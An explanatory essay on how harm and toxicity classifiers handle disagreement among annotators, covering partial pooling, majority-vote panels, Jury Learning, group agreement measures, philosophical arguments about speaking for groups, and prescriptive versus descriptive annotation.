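Xu and Jurgens report that most methods for modelling disagreement use some form of partial pooling, and that this approach has been the most successful. Neural networks usually pool indirectly, through layers that annotators share, so they don't calculate this formula.

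For the woman with four ratings, religion was a poor guide to whose ratings resemble hers. The formula does not require a demographic group, however. If all annotators average 1.8 on these texts, pooling her ratings towards that figure would give an estimate of 1.6 instead of 2.5.

### Outvoting dissenters on a panel

Now suppose a platform wants one verdict from Muslims. It draws five Muslim annotators at random and takes a majority vote. If 30% of the group dissents, the dissenters win when at least three of the five are dissenters:

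- exactly three: 13.2%
- exactly four: 2.8%
- all five: 0.2%.

That adds up to about 16%. Dissenters lose more often with larger panels. They would win 30% of the time with a panel of one, 10% with a panel of nine and 2% with a panel of 25.

Software can repeat the vote with 100 simulated panels and report the most common verdict. Dissenters would win about 16 of those panels, but they need 51 for their verdict to be reported. The chance of that is less than one in a trillion, so a view that almost a third of the group holds practically never becomes the output. *Jury Learning* can also display individual jurors' votes, but a tool that passes on only the verdict discards them.

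The panels in this example represent the group accurately, and "harmful" is the majority's view. The mistake is to read the verdict as what Muslims think, rather than what most of them think.

### Who may speak for a group?

In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff argues that a speaker's social position affects what their words mean and whether people believe them, and that privileged people who speak for less privileged people have often reinforced those people's oppression. It doesn't follow that any member of a group may speak for the whole group. Alcoff asks whether a white woman can speak for all women and, if she can't, how narrowly to draw the categories. Alcoff has a white American parent and a Panamanian mestizo parent, so she finds it unclear which groups she could represent.

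Leslie Green's *Internal Minorities and Their Rights* (1994) is about minorities within minorities, such as gay members of a conservative religious community. People who defend special rights for a minority often argue that the majority can use its numbers to override the minority's interests. Green points out that a minority can do the same to its own members, so the same argument supports rights for them too. Green answers the objection that unhappy members can leave by arguing that people don't choose the culture they are born into, and that leaving it can mean losing their family and their sense of who they are.

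Leaving the group is also a poor remedy for dissenters in a dataset. A Muslim annotator who resents having her ratings pooled with other Muslims' can decline to state her religion. But if dissenters make up 30% of the group and half of them do this, their measured share falls to about 18%, although nobody has changed their mind. The group looks more united, and the remaining dissenters are easier to overlook.

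In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997), Susan Moller Okin argues that defenders of group rights pay more attention to differences between cultures than to differences of power within them. Her example is France, which quietly allowed immigrant men to bring several wives into the country during the 1980s. When reporters later interviewed the wives, they said they had barely tolerated polygamy in their home countries and found it unbearable in France. Okin therefore wants women, especially younger ones, to be fully represented when a state negotiates with a cultural group. Critics, including the legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri, replied that Okin relied on an outsider's picture of minority cultures.

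The members of a marginalised group who are included in a discussion may not be typical of the group. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò criticises deferring to whichever member of a marginalised group is present. The people who reach editorial meetings or university seminars have usually had advantages that most of the group lacks. Deferring to them can feel like listening to the group even when it leaves out the poorest members.

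Developers of a harm model can repeat this mistake when they recruit annotators. If they find Muslim annotators through a national advocacy organisation, they will get people who have thought hard about anti-Muslim speech and who may judge it differently from a Muslim taxi driver with no interest in activism. A crowdsourcing site instead favours people with free time, a computer and a reason to accept small payments. Both groups of annotators are right about what harms them, but other Muslims did not choose them as representatives.

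### When a group needs a common voice

The usual reply is that a group whose members each speak only for themselves may get nothing. Alcoff partly agrees and rejects the idea that people should retreat to speaking only for themselves. Her example is Rigoberta Menchú, who told foreign audiences about the killing of Indigenous people in Guatemala and presented her story as that of all poor Guatemalans. Many of them could not have reached that audience themselves, and the army would have benefited from silence.

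A small group can face a milder version of this problem on a platform. If Deaf users ask the platform to remove an insult, a report that they are split 70 to 30 gives it an excuse to do nothing. The literary theorist Gayatri Spivak called the deliberate, temporary use of a shared identity for a political purpose "strategic essentialism", although she later became unhappy with how people used the phrase.

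This reply justifies some common voices better than others. A trade union presents one position to an employer even when some members disagree, but those members could argue against it, vote on it and replace the people who negotiated it. An employer that surveyed its workers, averaged the answers and announced the result as the union's position would lack that justification. A group-conditioned harm model is much more like the employer's survey, because the platform chooses the group, the question and the method of counting.

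The platform's excuse is also bad. It can publish the 70 to 30 split and still remove the insult, on the grounds that serious harm to 70% of the people targeted, or even to 30%, is enough. The platform would need the group to look unanimous only if it treated disagreement among members as a reason to ignore them.

### Measuring agreement within a group

How often members disagree in practice is a question for data. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, proposed a way to compare agreement inside a group with agreement across its boundary. The version that later studies of safety ratings use has three measures:

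- **In-group agreement** compares pairs of annotators within a group. It equals 1 minus their observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.
- **Cross-group agreement** is the same calculation for pairs with one annotator inside the group and one outside it.
- **The Group Association Index**, or GAI, is in-group agreement divided by cross-group agreement.

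A GAI of 1 means that members of a group agree with one another about as much as with outsiders. A higher value means they agree more with one another, and a lower value means they agree more with outsiders. To test whether a result could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the annotators' demographic profiles many times and count how often the random groups produce a more extreme GAI than the real group.

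In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) applied these measures to AI-generated images. They recruited 630 annotators in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Each annotator saw about 50 images from a set of 1,000, along with the prompts that produced them. In-group agreement averaged only about 0.25.

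| Group | In-group agreement | Cross-group agreement | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, 18–27 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.38 |
| Black, 28–43 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1.29 |
| Black, 44 and over | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.06 |
| Black, all ages | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| East Asian, 44 and over | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Latine, 44 and over | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.83 |

The GAI values for Black annotators as a whole and for the two younger groups remained statistically significant after correction for testing many groups. The other three values in the table did not differ significantly from those of shuffled groups.

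Black annotators as a whole agreed with one another about as much as other annotators did, and their GAI was high mainly because they agreed less with people outside the group. But the two younger groups agreed more among themselves, while agreement within the older group was slightly below average. A single model for "Black readers" would therefore combine two fairly cohesive groups with a less cohesive one.

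Even in the most cohesive group, young Black annotators, members often disagreed with each other. The study used a five-point scale, but the figures are easier to picture as answers to a yes-or-no question on which half of all answers are "harmful". Two people answering at random would then disagree 50% of the time. With an in-group agreement of 0.33, two young Black annotators would disagree about 34% of the time, and a young Black annotator and an outsider would disagree about 38% of the time. The group's GAI of 1.38 corresponds to a difference of only about four percentage points in this example.

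The way the study recorded harm may also have hidden some dissent. Annotators rated how harmful they found an image and how harmful other people would find it, and the agreement measures used whichever rating was higher. A Black woman who rated an image 0 for herself and 3 for others was therefore counted as a 3, just like one who found it that harmful herself. Every group's average rating was higher for harm to others, so this probably affected many answers.

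### Panels of five and groups that agree more with outsiders

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same study, simulated the small panels that companies often use. For each image, the researchers drew five ratings from one group and five from everybody else, then averaged each set. They repeated this 100 times and kept the images that one side marked unsafe and the other marked safe in at least half of the repetitions. Among 450 images involving bias, the South Asian, Latine and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 that the other side passed.

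The simulation shows that a panel's membership can change its verdict, but it reveals less about dissent within a group. If a group's panels flag an image in 40% of the repetitions, the image drops out of the results, although many members may find it harmful. Each image also had only about six ratings from each ethnic group, so the 100 panels mostly reused the same people's answers.

In some groups that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed, members agreed more with outsiders than with one another. In one dataset, 104 annotators in the United States judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. Asian women had an in-group agreement of 0.07 and a cross-group agreement of 0.13, and the ratio of the two, called the GAI, was 0.54. White women had a GAI of 0.75. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that such groups contain subgroups who have more in common with outsiders. More data are needed,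 because there were only nine Asian women and neither result was statistically significant after correcting for testing many groups. If the pattern is real, pulling an Asian woman's ratings towards the average for Asian women would be worse than using everybody's average.

A high GAI can be misleading, as their second dataset shows. In it, 4,309 people from 21 countries rated the offensiveness of social media posts. Annotators over 50 from the researchers' "Sinosphere", a region centred on China, had a GAI of 2.2, far above any group in the image study. Their in-group agreement was only 0.14, but the index was high because their agreement with outsiders was even lower, at 0.06.

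### When groups agree no more than strangers do

In *P1SCO*, Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello (2026) measured agreement among 543 annotators in the United Kingdom and the United States. The annotators labelled 6,000 comments from Instagram, YouTube and Reddit with ten social dimensions, such as support, romance and conflict. These are not labels of harm, although judging that a comment expresses hostility is close to judging it harmful.

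The paper's figures don't support its general conclusion that demographically similar annotators agree more than annotators do overall. One of its two measures corrects for chance in the same way as in-group agreement above. Across ten dimensions, three platforms and four groups, that measure gives 120 figures to compare with overall agreement. To two decimal places, agreement within the group was higher in 50 cases, lower in 52 and the same in 18.

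The pattern also depended on the group. Women agreed with one another more than annotators overall did in 18 of their 30 comparisons, and British annotators did in 17. Men did so in only 8 and Americans in 7. On conflict in Reddit comments, men agreed with one another more than women did (0.36 against 0.27), but on Instagram women agreed more (0.47 against 0.43).

The other measure, Cohen's kappa averaged over pairs of annotators, makes annotators appear to agree much more. For "power" on YouTube it is 0.75, compared with 0.08 on the first measure. Kappa is supposed to correct for chance agreement, but here it is highest for the labels that annotators used least. Two people who both leave a rarely used label's box unticked probably count as agreeing, even if they would never tick it for the same comment.

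Cercas Curry and colleagues report agreement by gender and by nationality but leave combinations, such as British women, to future work. The image study suggests that combinations can matter, since annotators aged 18 to 27 had a GAI of only 1.04 overall, while Black annotators in that age group had a GAI of 1.38.

### Why higher agreement is not unanimity

Suppose a group of ten people judges many comments, and the vote is always eight to two. The group contains 45 pairs of people. On each comment, 28 pairs agree because both people are in the majority, and one pair agrees because both dissent, so 29 pairs agree, or 64%. Average agreement is 64% whether the same two people dissent every time or a different two dissent on each comment.

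When two of the ten annotators in a group dissent on each item, they may be different people each time or always the same two. If the dissenters change, everybody is sometimes in the minority, and the group's usual verdict is a fair guide to each member. If they are always the same two people, a model that predicts the usual verdict is wrong about both of them every time. Those two may share an experience that the other eight lack, such as growing up in a different country. An average over pairs of annotators cannot distinguish these cases.

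Average agreement can rise while a dissenter's position gets worse. If one of the two permanent dissenters adopts the majority's view, the vote becomes nine to one and agreement rises to 80%. The remaining dissenter is now more isolated, and the larger majority makes the group's verdict look more trustworthy.

Researchers have to follow individuals across texts to find permanent dissenters. They could check how often each annotator disagrees with the group's majority, then see whether the most frequent dissenters agree with one another. This requires many members of the group to rate the same texts. In the chatbot dataset, every annotator rated all 350 conversations. In the image study, each image had only about two ratings from young Black annotators, too few to show how that group divided over it.

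### Reporting the spread of opinion

The simplest remedy is to publish how a group's opinions divide instead of a single verdict. A 30% minority that would lose a vote then still appears as about 30%, even as the platform asks more people. But the platform has to ask enough people. If 30% of a group dissents, five random annotators will include no dissenter 17% of the time, and the group will look unanimous. For a 10% minority, a platform needs 29 annotators to have a 95% chance of including even one dissenter.

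Prabhakaran and colleagues also describe a measure called plurality size, the average share of a group that chose the most popular answer. It is a better guide than the GAI to how many members disagree with the group's verdict. A plurality size of 70% means that, on average, three in ten members gave another answer.

Reporting the spread of views within a group does not correct the estimate for a member whom the model has wrongly placed near the average through partial pooling. A settings page could show a Muslim user that 30% of Muslims find a comment harmless while the filter still treats her as one of the other 70%. She needs a way to correct the model's estimate of her own views, for example by rating more texts, or to choose her own threshold.

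### Modelling several views per group

A model could also represent each group by several typical views. Suppose a fifth of the Muslim annotators average 1 and the rest average 3.5, which gives the overall mean of 3 in the earlier example. A model that pulled each person's estimate towards the nearer of these two averages would estimate 1 for the woman with four ratings, instead of 2.5. With so few ratings, the model would sometimes choose the wrong average, and it would have no basis for choosing one for someone who had rated nothing.

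Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, tested the idea with language models and survey questions. Their system works in four steps:

1. It divides a country's population by age, gender and other traits relevant to the question, such as religion.
2. It invents one person for each group and writes several opinions that such a person might hold.
3. It predicts, for each opinion, how likely every answer to the survey question is.
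4. It averages the predictions within each group, then across groups.

One question for Pakistanis was whether protecting the environment should come before economic growth. The system created Aisha, a 25-year-old Muslim woman from a village in Punjab, and gave her several possible opinions. Under one, she had an 85% chance of agreeing, and under another, an 85% chance of disagreeing. A system with a single profile for "young Muslim woman" would have had to predict one of these answers or something vague in between.

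To see how much the variety mattered, the researchers removed it and generated one opinion per group. They also tried generating several opinions without any demographic groups. The table gives the distance between predicted and real answers for 2,088 questions across 131 countries, where 0 means that they match exactly:

| Model | Several views per group | One view per group | Several views, no groups |
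|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.287 | 0.306 | 0.302 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.267 | 0.340 | 0.311 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.268 | 0.385 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.276 | 0.396 | 0.315 |

Reducing each group to one view did more damage than removing the groups altogether, on all four models. This suggests that variety within groups can matter more than the boundaries between them when modeling opinion.

The gain could in principle have come from errors that cancel out across a country. To check this for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, Wu and colleagues used the original survey data to reconstruct the answers of real subgroups. Using several views per group reduced the error for those subgroups by about 30%. The one clear exception to the overall pattern was Mistral-7B, which did better with one view per group (0.275) than with several (0.328) on a smaller set of questions about health and the environment.

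These results concern survey opinions, so the experiment would need to be repeated with judgments of harm. A language model also writes the opinions, and it can reproduce stereotypes about how a group disagrees as easily as stereotypes about what it believes. Nobody knows how common each invented opinion is, so the system weights them equally within a group. If it writes two opinions for young Muslim women, it treats each as the view of half the group, even if only one woman in twenty holds the second.

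Before the system writes any opinions, a language model removes combinations of traits that seem implausible, and Wu and colleagues warn that this step can exclude real minorities. They also say that the system should not substitute for surveys or for consulting the people affected. A harm model trained on annotators' labels could avoid invented opinions by looking for clusters in group members' actual ratings.

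### Asking which identity mattered

The methods so far assume that being Muslim always affects a Muslim annotator's ratings. But she may dislike a joke because she is a nurse, or because it is badly written. A labelling form could include the question "Did anything about who you are affect this answer?" after each rating, and let her name one or more identities or say no. Her rating would then count towards a figure for Muslims only when she thinks being Muslim was relevant.

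Comments in the image study suggest that the standard categories miss some of what annotators consider relevant. One White woman wrote that an image showed Argentinians living in stereotypical poverty, and others mentioned professions. The study did not ask about nationality, so Rastogi and colleagues could not check whether annotators belonged to the national groups they mentioned. An optional question would have let annotators report their nationality.

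Letting raters mark which judgments their identity informed would help members who disagree with their group. A Muslim rater who finds a joke about Ramadan funny could mark that her religion informed her judgment. Her rating would then be evidence that Muslims disagree about such jokes, and developers would find it harder to dismiss as carelessness.

But people don't always know why they judge as they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose between identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right most often, but none mentioned its position as a reason. An annotator may likewise say that her religion made no difference when it did. Her answer shows which identity she considers relevant, but it doesn't prove what caused her rating.

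Many annotators might also skip the question. In the image study, only 8.4% of ratings came with an optional comment. If mostly people with strong feelings about their identity answer, a figure based on judgments made "as a Muslim" would overrepresent committed members, which is close to the problem Táíwò describes. A project could measure this by showing the question to a random half of its annotators. It could then compare three sets of ratings from Muslims: those from people who never saw the question, those marked as informed by religion, and those marked as not. If the ratings marked as informed by religion were much more severe than those from people who never saw the question, the developer would know that the question selects for a particular kind of Muslim as well as a particular kind of judgment.

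## Does majority voting avoid the problem?

A developer who finds group predictions too risky could stop collecting identities and go back to majority-vote labels. The model would then no longer predict what Muslims or women think. Perspectivists reply that it would still reflect the opinions of particular people, and that its users usually can't find out whose.

The toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues supports this reply. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon and colleagues (2022) calculated that the annotators who labeled it were 74% White. They trained a standard model on the combined labels and compared its predictions with individual annotators' ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. Although nobody had intended it, the model was least accurate for Black annotators, with an average error of 1.12 points, compared with 0.87 for White annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators.

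Keeping each annotator's labels separate would not be enough to prevent this. Gordon and colleagues point out that a model giving one answer per comment makes the smallest total error by matching the largest group.

Most people who reuse a hate speech dataset cannot find out whose opinions it contains. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) found that 78 datasets, more than half of those it surveyed, report nothing about their annotators' demographics. At least 48 settle disagreements between annotators by simple majority vote.

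Which group's opinions win a majority vote has to be measured for each dataset, though some perspectivists name a particular group. According to *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, majority voting typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. But in the toxicity data, where most annotators were women, the standard model's error was larger for men (0.94) than for women (0.86). *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) extracted rules that predict when each group of annotators will call something unsafe. Most of those annotators were also women, and their rules were closer than the men's to those of the majority vote.

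Two of the four objections also apply to majority voting. The fact that most readers find a post harmless doesn't make it certain that any one reader does. A platform that closes a woman's report because most annotators were not bothered ignores her evidence as completely as one that cites an estimate for women. The natural-kind and feedback objections are much weaker against majority voting, because the model never attributes an opinion to a named group.

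### How Jury Learning works

Gordon and colleagues wanted developers to choose openly whose opinions count. Their system works in four steps:

1. The developer describes who should fill each of twelve seats on a jury. A seat might be for any conservative, or for a Black LGBTQ+ woman.
2. A model predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate the new comment.
3. The program randomly picks annotators who fit the seats and averages their twelve predicted ratings.
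4. It repeats the third step 100 times and takes the median of the 100 averages. A result of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more counts as toxic.

The model in the second step is based on the design of film recommendation systems. It combines lists of numbers that represent the comment's content, the annotator's groups, and the individual annotator. Most annotators rated only about 20 comments, so the model uses the group lists to draw on ratings by people in the same groups. The list for the individual annotator allows a prediction to differ from the group's usual rating.

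How jury seats are divided among groups can decide the verdict. Suppose that Muslim annotators' predicted ratings of a comment average 1.5 and everyone else's average 0.7. A jury with four Muslims averages 0.97, so the comment passes. With five Muslims, the average is 1.03 and the comment is judged toxic. The program can search for the smallest change in seats that would reverse a verdict, which Gordon and colleagues call a counterfactual jury. A developer can also make the seats depend on the comment, for example by reserving six for women when a tweet contains "#metoo".

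How the ratings are combined also matters. If four jurors rate a comment 3 and the other eight see nothing wrong with it and rate it 0, the average is 1, which is enough to label the comment toxic. In a yes-or-no vote, the four would be outvoted. Averaging therefore protects a minority with strong feelings better than voting does, at least when the threshold is this low.

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on comments it had not seen. The standard model was off by 0.90 points on average. Adding only the annotators' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and also adding their individual identities reduced it to 0.61. More than two-thirds of the improvement came from knowing which individual was rating. The annotators were already in the training data, so these figures do not measure how well the system would predict the ratings of somebody who had never rated anything.

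### Whom moderators put on their juries

To see what juries people would choose, the researchers recruited 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord. Each moderator read a sample of comments from an imaginary platform and filled twelve jury seats by race, gender and political affiliation. Two used "Other" to mean "anyone", which left 16 usable juries.

The moderators gave non-White jurors about nine of every twelve seats, 2.9 times their share among the original annotators. They gave non-binary jurors 31.5 times their original share. Twelve of the 18 moderators were White, so most did not belong to the racial groups whose share they increased.

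On average, the juries changed 13.6% of the standard model's decisions. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time about the comments whose decisions changed, compared with 37.2% for the others.

These figures do not isolate the effect of choosing different jurors, because the jury verdicts and the standard decisions came from different kinds of model. Some verdicts would probably have changed even if the jury had matched the original annotators. Any two models are likely to differ on disputed comments, since a small change in score can push a borderline comment over the threshold. A fairer test would run the jury model twice, once with the moderators' seat allocations and once with 74% of the seats going to White annotators.

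Thirteen moderators mentioned diversity, equal representation or fairness as reasons for their choices, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments attacked. But three chose seats partly by how they expected a group to judge, for instance whether it would recognise comments as toxic when other groups did.

Choosing jurors this way is stereotyping in Beeghly's broad sense, and it happens before the model predicts anything. If a moderator adds women because he expects them to be severe, the predictions could correct his mistake, since they are based on the ratings of actual women, who may be lenient. But he can then replace those jurors after seeing the verdict, in which case he is choosing jurors for their answers.

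### What the system does about the ecological fallacy

Gordon and colleagues considered representing each group by a single voice, but rejected this because it would hide disagreement among members and promote the ecological fallacy. Their model predicts individuals instead, and its interface shows where each juror falls within the range of opinion in their group. It also shows how often juries with the same seats reached the opposite verdict. Developers can't use a seat if the dataset contains too few people who fit it.

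They concede that users could still mistake the verdict for what the group thinks, because moderation often needs a single decision and taking the median jury sets aside unusual juries. They also worry about annotators' privacy and about platforms using juries to avoid responsibility.

The answer works well for the predictions, since no step assumes that two Black annotators agree, but less well for the choice of seats. The moderators could sort people only by race, gender and politics, so they couldn't ask for jurors who had been harassed online, although the original survey covered harassment. How much the seats matter also depends on how well those categories explain disagreement. If race explains very little of the disagreement about a particular kind of comment, a jury with nine non-White members will judge it much as a random jury would, and calling the jury diverse will overstate the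 difference its makeup makes.

### When outsiders see more harm than the group does

The usual argument for consulting a target group is that its members notice harm that others miss. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, checked how often this happens. They started with 2,520 machine-generated statements about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. A language model then wrote short online conversations around the statements, which brought the total to 6,822 posts.

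The researchers recruited 828 annotators in the United States. Three members of the target group and three outsiders rated each post from 1 to 5, and a score above 3 counted as toxic. The two sides reached different verdicts on 27.5% of the posts. Suvarna and colleagues divide these disagreements into two kinds:

- **Missed harm:** in-group annotators call a post toxic and out-group annotators do not.
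- **Amplified harm:** out-group annotators call a post toxic and in-group annotators do not.

Amplified harm was more common than missed harm overall and for posts about Black people, and especially for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. Missed harm was more common for posts about Asian people, and the two were roughly balanced for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. Adding a conversation narrowed the gap between the two for posts about Asian and Black people and widened it for posts about the other six groups.

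Some of the 27.5% comes from using such small panels. The annotators' chance-corrected agreement was only 0.30 to 0.47, depending on the group. At that level, with 40% of posts toxic, a rough calculation suggests that two panels of three drawn from the *same* population would disagree on between 18% and 26% of posts. (The calculation uses a beta-binomial model, a standard way to describe opinions that vary from post to post.) But chance would produce missed and amplified harm about equally often, so the imbalance between them is better evidence of a real difference between members and outsiders than the total is.

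The wording of the question complicates that difference, because annotators rated how toxic, offensive or harmful a post was *to* the community in question, not whether it offended them personally. A lesbian annotator who is not offended by a remark but thinks it would upset other LGBTQ+ people could reasonably rate it 4. Her label is then a guess about her group, so a model trained on it learns what members believe about one another as well as what they feel.

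The in-group annotators were also an unrepresentative sample. Of the Jewish annotators, 90% were men, and of the Black annotators, 97% were Christian. So when outsiders saw more harm to Jewish people than "the in-group" did, the comparison was mostly with Jewish men who do paid online tasks. Suvarna and colleagues acknowledge that no group's score captures the range of its members' views.

### Whom to recruit and whom to predict

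Suvarna and colleagues recommend treating in-group labels as the gold standard. To test the value of those labels, they trained the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on three versions of the data. They then measured how often each version matched the in-group verdict on 669 new posts:

| Labels used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 64.3% |
| Out-group only | 72.3% |
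| Majority of both sides | 74.9% |
| In-group only | 75.2% |

A model trained on in-group labels classified about 19 more posts correctly than one trained on out-group labels, but only about two more than one trained on the majority vote, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. The gap was this small even though the test should favour in-group training, since in-group labels also served as the correct answers.

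Majority voting did well here because half the voters belonged to the target group. In an ordinary annotator pool, a small group might make up one annotator in twenty, or none. The experiment is therefore better evidence for recruiting annotators from the target groups than for abandoning majority voting.

It provides even less support for predicting what each group thinks. The trained model took a post and returned one answer, without using a reader's identity as input or producing separate scores for Muslims and non-Muslims. A platform could use it to learn from the people a text attacks without labelling users or stating a group's opinion.

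Recruiting in-group annotators appears to matter in practice. Perspective API matched the in-group verdict on only 58.6% of the test posts, and OpenAI's moderation service on 63.6%. About 60% of the posts in the whole dataset were not toxic, so a program that labeled every post non-toxic would have done about as well as Perspective. The posts were artificial and about identity groups, so either service might do better on ordinary abuse.

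### Why a fault in voting does not vindicate demographic groups

The case for group-conditioned models often runs like this:

1. Majority voting discards the judgments of people who are outnumbered.
2. Members of minority groups are often outnumbered.
3. Therefore a harm model should predict judgments separately for each demographic group.

*A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) responds to majority voting's suppression of minority-group opinions by modeling how perceived harm varies across pairs of annotator and target groups. One version of its method also covers disagreement within groups.

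Even if the first two claims are true, the third follows only if demographic groups are a better way of dividing people than the alternatives. A developer could respond to the same fault by reporting the split among all annotators, predicting each person's judgments, or grouping people who tend to judge alike. In *Jury Learning*, information about individuals reduced errors more than information about groups did.

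Sometimes annotators disagree for reasons that demographic data doesn't record. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites research on Venezuelan workers who appeared to make mistakes when labelling images. Their answers made sense in Spanish, because the Spanish and English words for the objects covered slightly different things. Sorting the workers by age, race and gender would not have explained the disagreement.

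Correcting the vote by group can also introduce a new error. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* suggests adding rules learned from underrepresented groups to those learned from the majority vote. Each rule can only make a sample look *less* safe, so the combined model would flag anything that any group's rules flag. This assumes that minorities are harmed because majorities are too lenient. But *ModelCitizens* found that members of several groups were often more lenient than outsiders. For these groups, adding reasons to flag a post would widen the gap between the model's judgments and their own, and might remove jokes or reclaimed words that they accept.

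### Deciding openly whose judgment counts

Fleisig and Blodgett ask perspectivists to make the value judgments that majority voting lets researchers avoid. Perspectivists would have to decide whether the task has a correct answer, whose perspectives determine it if it does, and whether some people's judgments count for more than others'. According to the paper, researchers who collect individual labels often leave these questions unanswered too, and most still test their models against majority-vote labels.

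The paper describes a range of options from "democratic" to "expert-driven". At the democratic end, every annotator counts equally, which suits a community setting its own norms. At the expert end, only some people's labels count, as when doctors label medical data. The paper treats lived experience as a kind of expertise, so a project could reasonably give Muslims more say about anti-Muslim comments. It recommends that developers choose a point on this range for each task and state their choice so that people can dispute it.

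In the earlier example with ten annotators, the text passes if everyone counts equally, but not if the minority has more than about 43% of the weight. The labels are the same in both cases, so we can't use accuracy to choose between the weightings, and somebody has to decide how much being the target of a text should count.

Giving group members' judgments more weight is different from predicting what members think. A platform could openly count Muslim annotators' ratings double on comments about Islam without implying that Muslims agree with one another or that a particular Muslim user will be offended. The policy would still depend on a demographic category, and someone would have to decide who is Muslim.

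The paper also warns against treating an annotator as biased because their answers are far from the average. Statistical bias means only that the answers differ from the average. The annotator may be the only one who recognises a coded insult, in which case any prejudice is in the average. Not every unusual label is valuable, so the paper suggests checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves and including a few items on which all reasonable people would agree. A project can then remove careless work without removing minority opinions.

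Giving each user a personal filter also leaves a choice to make. Fleisig and colleagues argue that personalisation replaces the question of whose judgment counts with the question of when personal settings are appropriate. A reader can sensibly choose to see crude jokes, but a reader's taste shouldn't decide whether a forum carries threats against a third person.

### The case for "bias negotiation"

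Majority voting also appeals to people who think that a fair system should not consider identity at all. Dunivin, Han and Bollenbocher (2026), in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*, argue that this can do harm too. They distinguish two risks:

- **Harm by omission:** a system ignores identity where it matters and misjudges the situation.
- **Harm by invocation:** a system brings identity in and stereotypes or excludes someone.

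Their example of omission is a chatbot that helps interpret a child's behaviour. Gender affects how children express distress and how readily adults suspect autism or ADHD, so a chatbot that ignores gender could repeat a familiar failure to recognise these conditions. They call the process of deciding when identity is relevant and how to reason with it "bias negotiation". A system could ask for missing information, set identity aside and explain why, express uncertainty, mention relevant social conditions, or change its answer when a user objects.

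A moderation assistant that followed this proposal would treat the target's identity as a reason to look more closely at a comment. It might ask a moderator whether an odd phrase is a known insult against Muslims, instead of assuming that it is harmless or that every Muslim would object. A harm model that only returns a score can't do this, so the proposal suits systems that hold a conversation.

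The evidence for it is thin. In one experiment, GPT-4o guessed whether men or women had written angry reviews of doctors. It was right 53% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 62% of the time when told to consider emotion and writing style. With the second prompt, it still classified 62% of the men as women. This is the inference objection again, because a stereotype can improve average accuracy and still be wrong about most of the people it is applied to. The experiment shows that the model had learned associations between gender and emotion, but not that it could determine when to use them.

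The study also included interviews with five chatbots in November 2024 about how they would handle identity. The chatbots described sensible principles, such as treating group tendencies as possibilities instead of certainties, but they were often vague about hard cases, and the interviews did not show how they act in real disputes. A better test would give a current system disputed comments and check whether it can distinguish those in which the target's identity changes the meaning from those in which it is irrelevant.

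### Asking whether a text breaks a rule

All the approaches so far collect opinions and then decide how to combine them. A platform could instead write a rule and train annotators to apply it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this prescriptive annotation. Descriptive annotation asks annotators for their own opinions. They argue that either can suit a particular purpose, but that most datasets have mixed the two, so their labels neither record a clear range of opinion nor apply one standard consistently.

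They illustrated the difference by randomly dividing 60 annotators into three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two groups judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, but only one of them received detailed guidelines.

| Instructions | Pairs that agreed | Agreement corrected for chance |
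|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

A short definition did not improve agreement among the annotators, who seem to have fallen back on their own opinions. Platforms that give annotators two sentences about "hateful content" and then count their votes are therefore probably counting opinions. The experiment measured only agreement, which can be high even when annotators are applying a bad rule.

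Majority voting makes more sense when annotators apply a detailed rule, because it removes mistakes. If each annotator applies the rule correctly 90% of the time and they make mistakes independently, a majority of three will be correct about 97% of the time. When annotators give personal opinions, a 30% minority has not made a mistake, and outvoting it removes accurate information about how people see the text.

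Annotators can also apply a rule without attributing opinions to readers. "Remove posts that call for people to be excluded because of their religion" depends on what a post says, so nobody has to estimate how many Muslims would object to the post. People can read the rule and challenge it, which they can't do with a preference that is only implicit in thousands of labels. Part of this advantage is usually lost because annotators don't record which guideline they relied on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that they should, so that a reviewer can trace a label to a particular guideline.

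Röttger and colleagues describe several drawbacks of annotation guidelines. No set of guidelines covers every post, so annotators must use their own judgment on the rest. Long guidelines take training and time to apply, and one leaked set for Facebook's moderators ran to 300 pages. Prejudice can also persist despite clear instructions. Röttger and colleagues cite work in which targeted prompts reduced but did not eliminate racial bias in hate speech labels, and they recommend a diverse group of annotators even when everyone applies the same rule.

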